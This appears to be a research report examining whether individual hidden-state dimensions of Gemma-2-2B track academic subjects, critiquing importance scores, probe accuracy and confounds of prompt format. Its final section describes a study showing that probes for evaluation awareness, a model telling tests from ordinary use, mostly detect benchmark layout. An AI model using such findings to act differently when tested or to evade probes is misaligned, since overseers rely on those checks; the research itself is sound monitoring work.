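The opening marker accounts for much of dimension 535's importance score. The dimension's value at the marker is 932.1, which adds 932.1/100 = 9.3 to the average in a 100-token prompt but only 932.1/200 = 4.7 in a 200-token prompt. Dimension 334 depends much less on the marker, which adds about 20 to its average in a 100-token prompt. Without the marker, dimension 334 would still rank first by a wide margin.

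The marker's share depends on length, so two subjects can have different scores just because their questions differ in length. The triangle prompt has about 45 words and the respiration prompt about 158. If mathematics questions are generally shorter, dimension 535 will score higher in mathematics even if its values are identical on every token the subjects share. It ranks fifth in mathematics and sixth in biology, which fits this explanation, although a difference of one rank could have many causes.

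In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much the marker dominates the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B. They ran the model on Wikipedia text and calculated the share of a middle layer's variance that lies along the first principal component, the direction in which the hidden states vary most.

| Tokens included | Share of variance along the first component |
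|---|---|
| All tokens | 76.5% |
| All except special tokens | 14.9% |
| All, with no opening marker added to the input | 8.8% |

This dominant direction carries little information about the content of a text. Delisle and Tan trained probes on four classification tasks, including one on the topic of news stories. In Gemma-2-2B, the probes averaged 86.0% accuracy both with the full hidden state and with the first component removed. With that component alone, they averaged 39.7%.

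The simplest remedy is to leave special tokens out of the average. This removes most of the problem for Gemma-2-2B, but other models need to be checked separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first position reduced the component's share from 96.6% to 2.9%. When the model was run without a marker, the share was still 98.2%, presumably because the first ordinary token took over the marker's role. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7% even with the first position excluded.

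### Large values below zero

The importance score takes absolute values within each layer, before averaging over layers. The token lists keep the sign:

a(t, j) = (1/L) Σₗ h(l, t, j)

A dimension can therefore earn a high score from large negative values, while its list contains only the tokens where those values are weakest.

Dimension 1393, which ranks second in both subjects, is the clearest case. It is positive only on the opening marker. In the triangle question, the next value is −17.9 and the tenth is −37.1, so every unlisted token must be lower still. The listed tokens include question marks, option letters and the word "alphabet", but the dimension is closest to zero on these. Finding out what drives it would require seeing the tokens with the most negative values.

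Dimension 1046, the supposed number detector, is close to zero even on its highest tokens in the triangle question, and it reaches only 8.8 in the question about tens digits. Its high importance score could come from negative values on ordinary words, or from a sign that changes from layer to layer. If a dimension were +20 on every token in half of the layers and −20 in the other half, its value in the token list would be 0 everywhere, but its score would be 20.

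This kind of cancellation can only make the values in the list look smaller than the score. It can't explain dimension 1393, where the listed averages are already far below zero. For dimension 1046, the published averages don't show which explanation is right, and both could be partly right. Values for each layer would distinguish the two explanations. Ranking tokens by how far they are from the dimension's usual value, in either direction, would also help.

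Dimension 987 raises the same difficulty. The three-sigma test that identified it as a mathematics dimension counts values far below the mean as well as those far above it. In the triangle question, 987 is above zero on only six of its listed tokens, which include the opening marker, "mathematics" and "school", but no digits or operators. Its values on most of the prompt are negative, and these presumably make up most of its score, so we can't tell from the list which tokens make it "active" in mathematics.

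On chemistry prompts, the dimension is highest on tokens such as "sulfuric", "iodine" and "calcium". The two findings are compatible if the dimension is high on chemical substances and low on much of the text in mathematics questions. Neither "mathematics dimension" nor "chemistry dimension" would then be a good name for it.

### How the tokens were labelled

The instruction to prefer subject categories was one source of bias in GPT-4o-mini's labels. Another was that Roh and colleagues gave the model lists of separate tokens, without their original sentences, and put the name of the subject under study into the categories. The model would probably label "acid" as a biological term when the subject was biology and as a chemical term when it was chemistry.

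This makes it easy to mistake a dimension that responds to content words in general for one specific to the subject under study. For example, dimension 1570's highest tokens in the respiration question include "energy", "production" and "molecules", which a labeller with a preference for biology might well accept as biology terms. In the mathematics questions, they include "integers", "digit" and "triangle". Someone who saw only one of these lists could conclude that the dimension was specific to that subject.

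The labelling also leaves out evidence that a dimension responds to format. Roh and colleagues excluded special tokens, a category in which they include line breaks and other white space. For dimension 1807, five of the ten highest-ranked tokens in the respiration question are line breaks. Excluding them would make such a dimension seem to respond more to words, and therefore to the subject, than it does.

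The percentages also have no comparison group. *DECODE* (2026), a study of automated explanations for sparse autoencoder features, points out that looking only at examples with high activations can't show whether an explanation is specific to them. Its metrics therefore measure how well an explanation separates these examples from randomly chosen ones with no activation. The equivalent for a biology dimension would be to count how many biological terms have low values and how many other words have high ones. It would also help to know what share of all tokens the same labeller would call biological. Based on the generous word count of the lipids prompt given earlier, that share would be about one in five, so 73% for dimension 2106 is probably well above the background rate.

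Looking only at a dimension's highest values also tends to make it seem more consistent than it is across its full range. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people looked at examples that activated a feature and tried to spot one that did not belong. They succeeded 78% of the time when the examples came from the top tenth of activations, but 65% of the time on average.

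High scores on an automated test can mean little without controls. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports that a method for inferring human-readable properties scored well on features that were random or corrupted. The choice of text also determines which features researchers can score, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026).

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a list of top examples can be misleading when it comes from one kind of text. They used BERT's final hidden state for a special token to summarize each sentence. They call the 768 coordinates of that hidden state "neurons", but this report calls them dimensions.

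The researchers collected the ten sentences with the highest values for a dimension in each of four datasets. For dimension 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and mostly began with a date. Those from novels were about characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Each list suggested a clear concept, but the concepts were unrelated.

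To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values in a dimension | 25 | 80% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

Across the four datasets, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per dimension. The result for random directions is more troubling, because nobody would expect a random mixture of 768 coordinates to stand for a concept. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes from this experiment that having a convincing description did not distinguish a coordinate of the model from a random direction.

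Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion mainly to the geometry of the hidden states. Sentences from the four datasets occupied different regions, and a simple classifier could tell most of the datasets apart. Within each region, similar sentences lay close together, so the most extreme sentences in a dataset along any direction will often be neighbours and have something in common. The annotators' habits also contributed. The most generous annotator recorded 1.6 patterns per set and the strictest 0.56.

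Some dimensions did have a stable relation to certain words, although a list of top sentences from one dataset was a poor way to find them. Within a given dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the dimension's value for about a quarter of dimension-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets, but that is far more than chance would produce.

MMLU prompts could easily produce the same illusion, because each subject is in effect a small dataset with its own vocabulary and notation, and the hidden states of different subjects form separate clusters. Roh and colleagues compared subjects, which is how they found the two roles of dimension 987. But all of their comparisons are between exam prompts in the same format, so they can't show whether a dimension would have the same role in an encyclopaedia article or a conversation. However, BERT is a different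 kind of model from Gemma-2-2B, and its summary token isn't equivalent to Gemma's individual tokens. The random-direction test would be easy to repeat on Gemma, and would show how often a list of top tokens looks biological by chance.

### Why dimension 2106 is harder to explain away

Dimension 2106 is the researchers' strongest evidence against a purely format-based explanation. Its highest tokens change from words about respiration to words about fats while the layout stays fixed. All twenty of its highest tokens across the two prompts come from the questions and answer options rather than the header or instruction, and even "biology" is not among them.

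This rules out most of the problems that affect the other dimensions. The header is the same in both prompts, so it can't explain why the values are highest on particular words in the question. The opening marker doesn't appear in the lists. The values are between 37 and 49, so these tokens don't rank highest merely because the rest of the prompt is strongly negative. The labeller's preference for biology doesn't matter either, because anyone can read the tokens directly.

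The header might still contribute by leading the model to treat later words as biological. Some of the listed words would not suggest biology in other contexts, yet "solid" has a value of 38.1 and "tails" 39.8, close to the 38.6 for "lipids". These values could reflect the surrounding discussion of fats, the header, or a general response to concrete technical nouns. Deleting the header would test whether it contributes, and showing the model the same sentences outside an exam would test whether the response depends on the exam format.

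The examples also leave open whether dimension 2106 responds to biology or only to molecules. Respiration and lipids are both topics in biochemistry, so most of the listed words would also fit a dimension for molecules. The high values on "mitochondria" and "X chromosome" in other biology prompts suggest that the dimension is broader than that. Chemistry questions would be a harder test than mathematics questions, because they contain "acid" and "energy" but rarely mention cells. The variances reported for 2106 cover only biology, mathematics and computer science.

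## Is the subject held in single dimensions or spread over many?

Dimension 2106 of Gemma-2-2B may well respond to biology, but hundreds of other dimensions could each hold a little information about the subject too. To measure how much of the information lies in one dimension, researchers can compare what a classifier recovers from that dimension alone with what it recovers from all of them.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

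A linear probe takes the hidden state's value along one direction and checks whether it exceeds a threshold:

predict "biology" if w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d > c

To train the probe, researchers run the model on labelled prompts and save the hidden states. They then adjust the probe's weights and threshold, leaving the model unchanged, until the probe's predictions match the labels as often as possible.

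A probe that uses 2,304 dimensions can nearly always separate 100 training prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its accuracy is therefore informative only on prompts that were not in its training set.

Even then, the probe may rely on a different property from the one its trainers intended. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a grammar probe that recognises individual words and gets their grammatical category as a by-product. A biology probe could likewise recognise the word "mitochondria" or the typical length of a biology question. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that accurate concept probes often rely heavily on spurious correlations.

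In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, using the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "dog" might always have tag 17, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only predict them by recognising words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

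| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes predict grammatical tags equally well, but the second could learn almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Its accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

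A control task has to match the shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. States from early in the chain led to the right answer more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. For school subjects, the equivalent would be to shuffle the subject labels among prompts from the same dataset, which only works if each dataset covers several subjects.

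A probe's accuracy also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B, using a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden state into features. They listed the features that matched the probe's weights most closely and those that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 of the top 100 features were on both lists. Removing features on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

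*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects and found that replacing some tokens changed the count, even though probes could recover little about the count from those tokens. Ranking dimensions by their weight in a subject probe would therefore not show which ones the model needs to answer questions.

### Domain traces in four models

Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, looked for subjects in the hidden state as a whole. They grouped 30 of the MMLU subjects into mathematics, biomedicine, law and humanities. For each question, they calculated the standard deviation across all dimensions of the last token's hidden state at each layer. This reduces a question to a trace with one number per layer, 18 for Gemma-2B and 32 for Phi-3-mini, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

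Traces from the same domain tended to run close together, but the domains were far from completely separated. Mathematics and biomedicine overlapped, especially in Gemma-2B, and in Llama2-7B only law stood out clearly at first glance. Versions of Phi-3-mini and Llama2-7B that other developers had fine-tuned for particular fields mostly kept the same traces.

We can't tell from these traces whether a subject is held in one dimension or many, because the standard deviation doesn't depend on which dimensions have which values. Suppose a hidden state has 2,304 dimensions, half at 1 and half at −1, so its standard deviation is 1. Raising a single dimension to 100 would increase the standard deviation to 2.3, and so would multiplying every value by 2.3. A gap between the traces for law and mathematics could come from either kind of change.

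The researchers checked whether the traces depended on the prompt by adding other datasets with different templates. In mathematics, they used four:

| Dataset | How the prompt is laid out |
|---|---|
| MMLU mathematics | Instruction, question, lettered options, "Answer:" |
| GSM8K | "Q:", a word problem, "A:" |
| Orca-Math | The problem alone |
| MATH | Instruction to put the answer in a box, "QUESTION:", a formula, "FULL ANSWER:" |

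In Phi-3-mini, the traces for datasets in the same domain varied in the early layers, particularly in law, but became stable from about layer 16. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues concluded that hidden states capture basic characteristics of a domain and not just surface features of the text.

The check is evidence against the explanation that all the traces in a domain are alike because their prompts share a template. It doesn't separate subject from format in general, because each added dataset covers one subject and has its own layout. CaseHOLD, for example, contains only law, and its prompts ask the model to complete an excerpt from a court opinion. No mathematics question appears in that layout and no legal question appears between "Q:" and "A:", so anything that identifies the dataset also identifies the subject.

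MMLU is the exception, since the researchers used one template for all its domains. But its questions still differ in length and style. The law example they print has about 150 words, while the mathematics example is a single sentence followed by four one-digit options. They also randomly left the chat template out of some mathematics prompts, which varied the format within a dataset, but only by whether the template was present.

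*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends reporting how well the same hidden states predict which dataset a prompt came from. If they predict the dataset perfectly, success at predicting the subject adds no evidence of subject knowledge. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters might not generalise to other datasets with the same domain label.

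They also trained a small neural network to assign questions to the four domains, using Phi-3-mini's hidden states on 4,000 MMLU questions. They then sent mathematics questions to a version of Phi-3-mini fine-tuned for mathematics, biomedical questions to a medical version, and the rest to the original model. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of two alternatives. One sends every question to the model assigned to its dataset's true domain, and the other uses DeBERTa, a separate text classifier, to choose the domain.

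| Dataset | True domain | Hidden-state classifier | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.683 | 0.665 | 0.668 |
| GSM8K | 0.400 | 0.560 | 0.395 |
| MATH | 0.057 | 0.144 | 0.060 |
| MedMCQA | 0.258 | 0.270 | 0.261 |
| USMLE | 0.228 | 0.241 | 0.228 |
| CaseHOLD | 0.487 | 0.492 | 0.487 |
| Average | 0.352 | 0.395 | 0.350 |

The average improved by 12%, and nearly all of the gain came from GSM8K and MATH. This is odd if the classifier does well because it recognises subjects. A classifier that recognised every GSM8K question as mathematics would send them all to the mathematics model and score 0.400. To reach 0.560, the actual classifier must have sent at least 16% of the questions to a different model. DeBERTa's results are much closer to what accurate subject recognition would produce.

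The hidden states were evidently useful for choosing a model, perhaps because they reflect what kind of answer a question needs. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues argue for choosing models by hidden states instead of rigid domain labels. But the routing gain is not evidence that the hidden states identify the subject, since the classifier achieved that gain by departing from the subject.

### Correlations between dimensions

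*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* describes a method that tracks individual dimensions but looks at how they vary together. Although the paper calls them neurons, they are dimensions in the sense used here, because it takes their values from the hidden states and counts 896 per layer in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the length of that model's hidden state.

For each text, the researchers calculated the correlation between every pair of dimensions across the tokens. The correlation is near 1 when two dimensions rise and fall on the same words, and near −1 when they move in opposite directions. The 896 dimensions form about 401,000 distinct pairs. A linear probe then used these correlations to predict which of ten MMLU-Pro subjects a question came from. On average, it did 9.39% better than a probe on the activations themselves, and it did over 28% better on the subject with the largest gap.

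A correlation doesn't change if a dimension's values all shift by a constant or grow by the same factor. The probe on correlations therefore predicted subjects without information about each dimension's average size, which Roh and colleagues' importance score measures. This suggests that much of the information about a subject lies in relations among many dimensions. But this probe also had hundreds of times as many inputs as the probe on activations, so it could learn more by itself. A control task with random labels would show how much of its advantage came from this extra capacity.

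Question length and notation could also help the probe. Correlations are noisier when a question has fewer tokens, and the dimensions that rise together in a mathematics question full of symbols differ from those in a paragraph of legal prose.

The differences between subjects were small compared with the similarities. When the researchers averaged the correlations for each subject, the patterns for every pair of subjects correlated above 0.9. Mathematics, physics and engineering correlated above 0.98 with one another but below 0.95 with law. In a separate test on general web text, nearly 40 of the 50 most strongly connected dimensions were the same for every text.

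The paper's "STEM neuron" is one of these dimensions, number 894 in layer 12. Changing it had a 3.57 times greater effect on science and technology answers than on social science answers. This is the best evidence here for a single dimension, because it comes from an intervention rather than a probe.

However, a changed answer does not necessarily mean that the model has lost knowledge. Qwen2.5-0.5B is very small, and if its answers to technical questions are mostly guesses, a slight disturbance could change them more easily than its answers to questions it can answer reliably. In that case, many other dimensions would also have ratios well above 1. Comparing dimension 894's ratio with the typical ratio for other dimensions in the same layer would show how unusual it is.

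### Experts tied to domains

Mixture-of-experts models have alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. Experts could specialise too, but each is much bigger than a dimension, and its output can change every dimension of the hidden state. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, looked for experts tied to domains in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE, which have 8, 64 and 60 experts per layer.

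One measure of an expert's association with a domain multiplies how often the domain's tokens activate the expert by the router's certainty when selecting it. By this measure, only a minority of experts were strongly associated with one domain. General experts, which the router used about equally across domains, did most of the processing.

Each of these domains was an entire benchmark rather than a school subject. The three were emotion labels for lines from a television show, GSM8K word problems, and MMLU with all 57 subjects together. The benchmarks differ in format as well as content, so an expert that activates more on one of them could be responding to either difference. The words that most often activated MMLU's domain experts included "revolution", "treaty" and "hypertension", which come from different subjects and at most suggest that these experts handle specialised vocabulary in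 general.

Hu and colleagues also changed the router's scores for these experts. In Mixtral, raising the scores increased accuracy on GSM8K from 80.1% to 82.1%, and lowering them reduced it to 78.1%. On MMLU, raising them increased accuracy from 63.2% to 64.2%, and lowering them reduced it to 63.0%. So the experts have some effect, but the comparison doesn't include randomly chosen experts. The GSM8K results are also puzzling, because in all three models boosting the domain experts gave the same accuracy, to four digits, as boosting "driver experts", a group selected for its influence on the output. These results therefore can't show a benefit specific to domain experts.

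### Reading subjects from the signs of many dimensions

The most detailed test of single coordinates is in Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims*, which records only the sign of each value, not its size. Nalagatla ran every token in the vocabulary through the model by itself and saved the signs of its hidden state at one layer. Nalagatla then chose 175 categories, such as animals, emotions, metals, biology and physics, with 50 example words for each.

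A dimension's score for a category depends on how much more often it has a given sign on the example words than on the rest of the vocabulary:

score = (1 + p_category − p_rest) / 2

Here p is the share of words on which the dimension is positive, or the share on which it is negative if most of the category's words are negative. If a dimension is positive on 90% of the animal words and 30% of all other words, its score is (1 + 0.9 − 0.3)/2 = 0.80. This equals the AUC, the probability that a random animal word ranks above a random other word, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

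To combine dimensions, Nalagatla took every dimension that scored at least 0.75 for a category and recorded its expected sign. A new word's score is the share of these dimensions on which the word has the expected sign.

| Model | Best single dimension (AUC) | Sign pattern (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.980 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.772 | 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.993 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.792 | 0.978 |

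The figures are averages over the categories. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026), a later version, reports somewhat higher values of 0.85 to 0.88 for the best dimension and at least 0.998 for the sign pattern.

A dimension with an AUC of 0.80 does much better than chance, but it is not enough to identify a category on its own. In Qwen 3.5-4B, which has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, the dimension in the example would be positive on 45 of the 50 animal words and on roughly 74,000 other tokens. Combining many such dimensions helps because their errors are largely independent. If 65 dimensions each had the expected sign on 85% of animal words and 35% of other words, an animal word would match about 55 of them and another word about 23, with few words in between.

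These results support the idea that coordinates are meaningful. In Qwen 3.5-4B, the best dimension for physics scored at least 0.85, and those for biology and mathematics scored between 0.80 and 0.85. In an untrained copy of the model, the best dimension averaged only 0.608, and no category had one that reached 0.75. Random sets of 50 words in the trained models also scored well below the real categories. Exam format can't be the cause of the high scores, because the model saw no header, question or answer options.

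But the categories consist of words, so the results show that some dimensions respond to subject vocabulary, not that they track the topic of a passage. The patterns carry over to running text to some extent. Nalagatla tested words with two meanings and found that in three of the four models, the words matched a category's pattern better in the relevant context about 78% of the time. For example, "train" matched 93% of the vehicle pattern when it meant a vehicle and 45% in "train the network". The fourth model, Qwen3-32B, did little better than chance.

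The success of the sign patterns is weaker evidence for special coordinates than the success of single dimensions. Words in the same category usually have similar hidden states, which share most of their signs in almost any coordinate system. Two vectors 45° apart, for example, have the same sign on an average of 75% of randomly chosen axes. A sign pattern would therefore probably still work after a random rotation. If the original coordinates are special, the score of the best single dimension should fall after rotation, as kurtosis did in Elhage and colleagues' experiment.

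Nalagatla also trained an ordinary probe, which reached 0.9997. Almost all of its weights had the sign that each dimension's own score would predict. Nalagatla takes this as evidence that there is no need to search for directions. However, a probe that weights hundreds of dimensions itself uses a direction, although one that is easy to build from the separate scores.

An intervention also suggested that the information is spread over many dimensions. Nalagatla reversed the signs in a category's pattern as the model ran and measured how the next-token scores of that category's words changed. In most cases the scores fell by 5 to 24 points, while reversing random dimensions had much less effect. Reversing a single dimension did nothing, and the effect appeared only with more than about 200 to 500 dimensions. The categories tested were animals, numbers, colours, food and countries, so school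 subjects might behave differently.

### Why a ranking by magnitude could miss these dimensions

The dimensions in a category's pattern also change from layer to layer. Nalagatla measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of dimensions two sets share divided by the number of distinct dimensions across both sets. The average between non-adjacent layers was 0.042, so if two layers each had 65 dimensions for biology, they would share about five. A dimension could therefore help identify biology words at layer 24 but not at layer 8.

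The low overlap may overstate the change. A dimension counts only if its score is at least 0.75, so one that fell from 0.76 to 0.74 would leave the set even though its behaviour had hardly changed. Still, an overlap this low is a problem for any method that assigns each dimension one role throughout the model.

Roh and colleagues' importance score averages magnitudes over all the layers, and Gemma-2-2B has 26. Suppose a dimension has an average magnitude of 8 on biology prompts in two layers, where it distinguishes biology from other subjects, and 1 in the other 24. Its score is (2 × 8 + 24 × 1)/26 = 1.54. The cut-off for the top 100 in biology is 1.88, so the method would discard the dimension.

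The score also ignores sign. A dimension that averages +5 on biology prompts and −5 on mathematics prompts would separate the two subjects by its sign, but its score would be 5 in both. Dimension 334 ranks first in both subjects, but its sign is nearly always positive and so carries almost no information about the subject.

Nalagatla's results suggest that the dimensions with the largest values matter most for a given prediction. When Nalagatla replaced every value in Qwen 3.5-4B's final hidden state with its sign, the model's original next token was still among the top five predictions 84% of the time. Using only the 800 dimensions with the largest values raised this to 90%. But 800 is nearly a third of the dimensions, and they can differ from prompt to prompt, so this gives no reason to expect a fixed list of 100 dimensions to contain a subject.

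Dimension 2106 probably responds to biological words through much of the model, since its high values on them are averages over all the layers. That doesn't fit easily with the idea that dimensions change roles at every layer. One possible explanation is that each block adds to the existing hidden state, so a large value tends to persist while a small one can easily change sign. Gemma-2-2B could then have a few dimensions with large values and stable roles, alongside many with smaller values and changing roles. A ranking by average magnitude would mostly find those with large values. Researchers could measure how much the others contribute by removing the 100 highest-ranked dimensions from the hidden states and training a new subject probe on the rest.

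## How can an experiment vary subject and format separately?

Biology and mathematics exams differ in layout, length and wording as well as subject, so a probe or a search for single dimensions can pick up those differences instead of the subject. Collecting more prompts of the same kind doesn't help, because the new biology questions will differ from the mathematics questions in the same ways. Researchers need some prompts that vary the subject while keeping the format fixed, and others that vary the format while keeping the subject fixed.

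### What changes along with the subject

At least six things vary with the subject in exam prompts, and each needs its own control.

| What varies | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Subject header | Names biology in one set and mathematics in the other | No header, a neutral header or a false one |
| Length | The respiration question has over three times as many words as the triangle question | Match lengths and exclude the first tokens |
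| Answer options | Numbers in mathematics, sentences in biology | Shuffle the options, or ask the question without them |
| Notation | Formulas, brackets and line breaks | Write the same question as prose |
| Difficulty | The model answers one subject correctly more often | Match questions on the model's accuracy |
| Source | Different people wrote each subject's questions for different exams | Take each subject from several datasets |

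To separate the label from the content, a researcher can put a mathematics header on each biology question and a biology header on each mathematics question, then compare these prompts with the correctly labelled ones. If a dimension responds to the label, its value on the question will change with the header, whereas if it responds to the content, its value will stay the same under either header. The comparison should use only tokens after the header, because otherwise a dimension that responds only to the word "biology" would seem to respond to the label throughout the prompt.

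A header that contradicts the question could have its own effect, so the comparison also needs prompts with no false information. A neutral header of the same length, such as one that mentions "a school subject", changes the prompt less than deleting the header, which would shorten the prompt by about a dozen tokens and remove a cue that an exam question is coming.

Matching the length of the prompts keeps the opening marker's share of the average equal across subjects. Excluding the marker is simpler but may not be enough. Roh and colleagues report that dimension 334 has a value of 324 on "The", the first word after the marker in the respiration prompt, more than twice its value on "biology". Leaving out the first few tokens would exclude both the marker and this first word.

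Shuffling the answer options keeps the position of the right answer from correlating with the subject, but the wording of the options still differs between subjects. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) counted 352 MMLU questions with a "None of the above" option. These make up about 2.5% of the benchmark but 33% of conceptual physics and 22% of moral disputes, so a dimension that responds to the phrase could be mistaken for a conceptual physics dimension. Shuffling can also make questions harder. On MMLU-Pro, *ABCD* (2026) found that even minor changes in answer position substantially reduced many models' accuracy, which is a reason to average results over several orders.

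Asking the question without options removes more of the format, but many questions depend on their options. For example, "Which statement about lipids is not correct?" has no single answer without them. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) describes a filter that removes such questions, which kept 7,130 of the 12,032 in MMLU-Pro. A stricter filter in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) kept about 5,500, with a larger share from subjects with numeric answers, such as engineering and mathematics. The paper corrected for this by drawing a sample of 800 questions balanced across subjects. A study of subject dimensions would need the same correction. It should also use the same questions in both formats, because otherwise the multiple-choice set would include types of question missing from the prose set.

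Difficulty is harder to control, because subjects can require different kinds of work even in the same layout. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) compares how hidden states change during correct and incorrect answers to MMLU-Pro questions. In a reasoning model, the gap between correct and incorrect answers was largest in science and mathematics and much smaller in subjects such as law and history. In a model without reasoning training, the gap was small in every subject. A difference between subjects could therefore reflect how much reasoning they require. Choosing questions that the model answers with equal accuracy across subjects would reduce this problem, but a recall question and a calculation can have the same success rate and still require different kinds of work.

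### The crossed design

A crossed design puts every subject in every format. Each combination of a subject and a format is a cell, and the activation on any prompt is a sum of five parts:

activation = grand mean + subject effect + format effect + interaction + noise

The grand mean is the average over all cells. The subject effect is a subject's average minus the grand mean, and the format effect is a format's average minus the grand mean. The interaction is what remains of a cell's average after subtracting the grand mean and both effects. Noise is the variation between prompts in the same cell.

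The values in this example are invented:

| | Multiple choice | Prose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 40 | 12 | 26 |
| Mathematics | 38 | 10 | 24 |
| Average | 39 | 11 | 25 |

The format averages differ by 39 − 11 = 28 and the subject averages by 26 − 24 = 2. Each effect is half the difference, so the format effects are +14 and −14, and the subject effects are +1 and −1. For biology in multiple choice, adding the effects to the overall average gives 25 + 1 + 14 = 40, which matches the cell exactly. The sums also match the other three cells, so there is no interaction.

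The researcher finds each factor's share of the variance between cells by squaring its effect in each cell, adding up the squares, and dividing by the total for both factors. Subject contributes 4 × 1² = 4 and format contributes 4 × 14² = 784, so subject explains 4/788, or about 0.5%. A researcher with only biology exams and mathematics prose would have seen values of 40 and 10 and might have reported a strong biology dimension, although format accounts for 28 points of the 30-point difference.

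The share explained by subject depends on how different the formats are. Suppose the second format were another exam layout instead of prose, with values of 39 for biology and 37 for mathematics. The subjects would still differ by 2 in the dimension's own units, but subject would explain 80% of the variance between cells. The difference therefore belongs in the results alongside the share.

Whether a difference of 2 is real depends on the noise. With 50 separate questions in each cell and a standard deviation of 5, the subject difference has a standard error of 0.7, so a difference of 2 is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. That would be good evidence for a dimension chosen in advance. But if a researcher searched all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B and they varied independently, about 11 would be at least that far from zero by chance. Shuffling the subject labels within each format and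 repeating the search would show how large a difference chance can produce.

### What an interaction would mean

Suppose the mathematics values were 20 in multiple choice and 12 in prose, while biology stayed at 40 and 12. The subjects would then differ by 20 in multiple choice and not at all in prose, so the average difference of 10 would describe neither format. Such a dimension might respond to the header, to typical answer options, or to content that the model processes only when it has to choose an answer.

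An interaction can also reverse an effect. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) reports that English responses were about 224 words longer than Norwegian ones when the prompt was in English, but about 76 words shorter when the prompt was in Norwegian. On average, responding in English added (224 − 76)/2 = 74 words, which is 150 words away from the effect for either prompt language.

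Some interactions only reflect a difference in scale. If biology and mathematics had values of 40 and 20 in multiple choice and 12 and 6 in prose, the subject difference would shrink from 20 to 6, but biology's value would be twice that of mathematics in both formats. If the noise shrank in proportion, the dimension would distinguish the subjects equally well in both. Readers can see this only if researchers publish the average for every combination of subject and format.

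### A worked case: evaluation or ordinary use?

The closest experiment is about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers often train probes to detect it by contrasting benchmark questions with chat messages, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied layout and purpose independently.

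| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free form | First lines of dialogues from MuTual | User requests from ShareGPT |

ARC contains school science questions, MuTual tests reasoning about dialogues, and ShareGPT contains conversations that people had with ChatGPT. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, rewrote the user requests, with instructions to preserve the task and avoid mentioning evaluation.

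The median benchmark question was 248 characters long, and the median user request was 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of user requests from each band, which gave 1,076 prompts per class with similar lengths. Devbunova did not match lengths in the other two cells, where the rewritten requests were slightly longer and the dialogue lines were shorter.

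Devbunova ran the prompts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained linear probes on the last token's hidden state at several layers. Devbunova trained the standard probe on benchmark questions and free-form user requests, where format and purpose always change together. For the paired probe, Devbunova pooled all four cells so that each label appeared in both formats. 20% of the prompts were kept for testing. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

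| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue lines from MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

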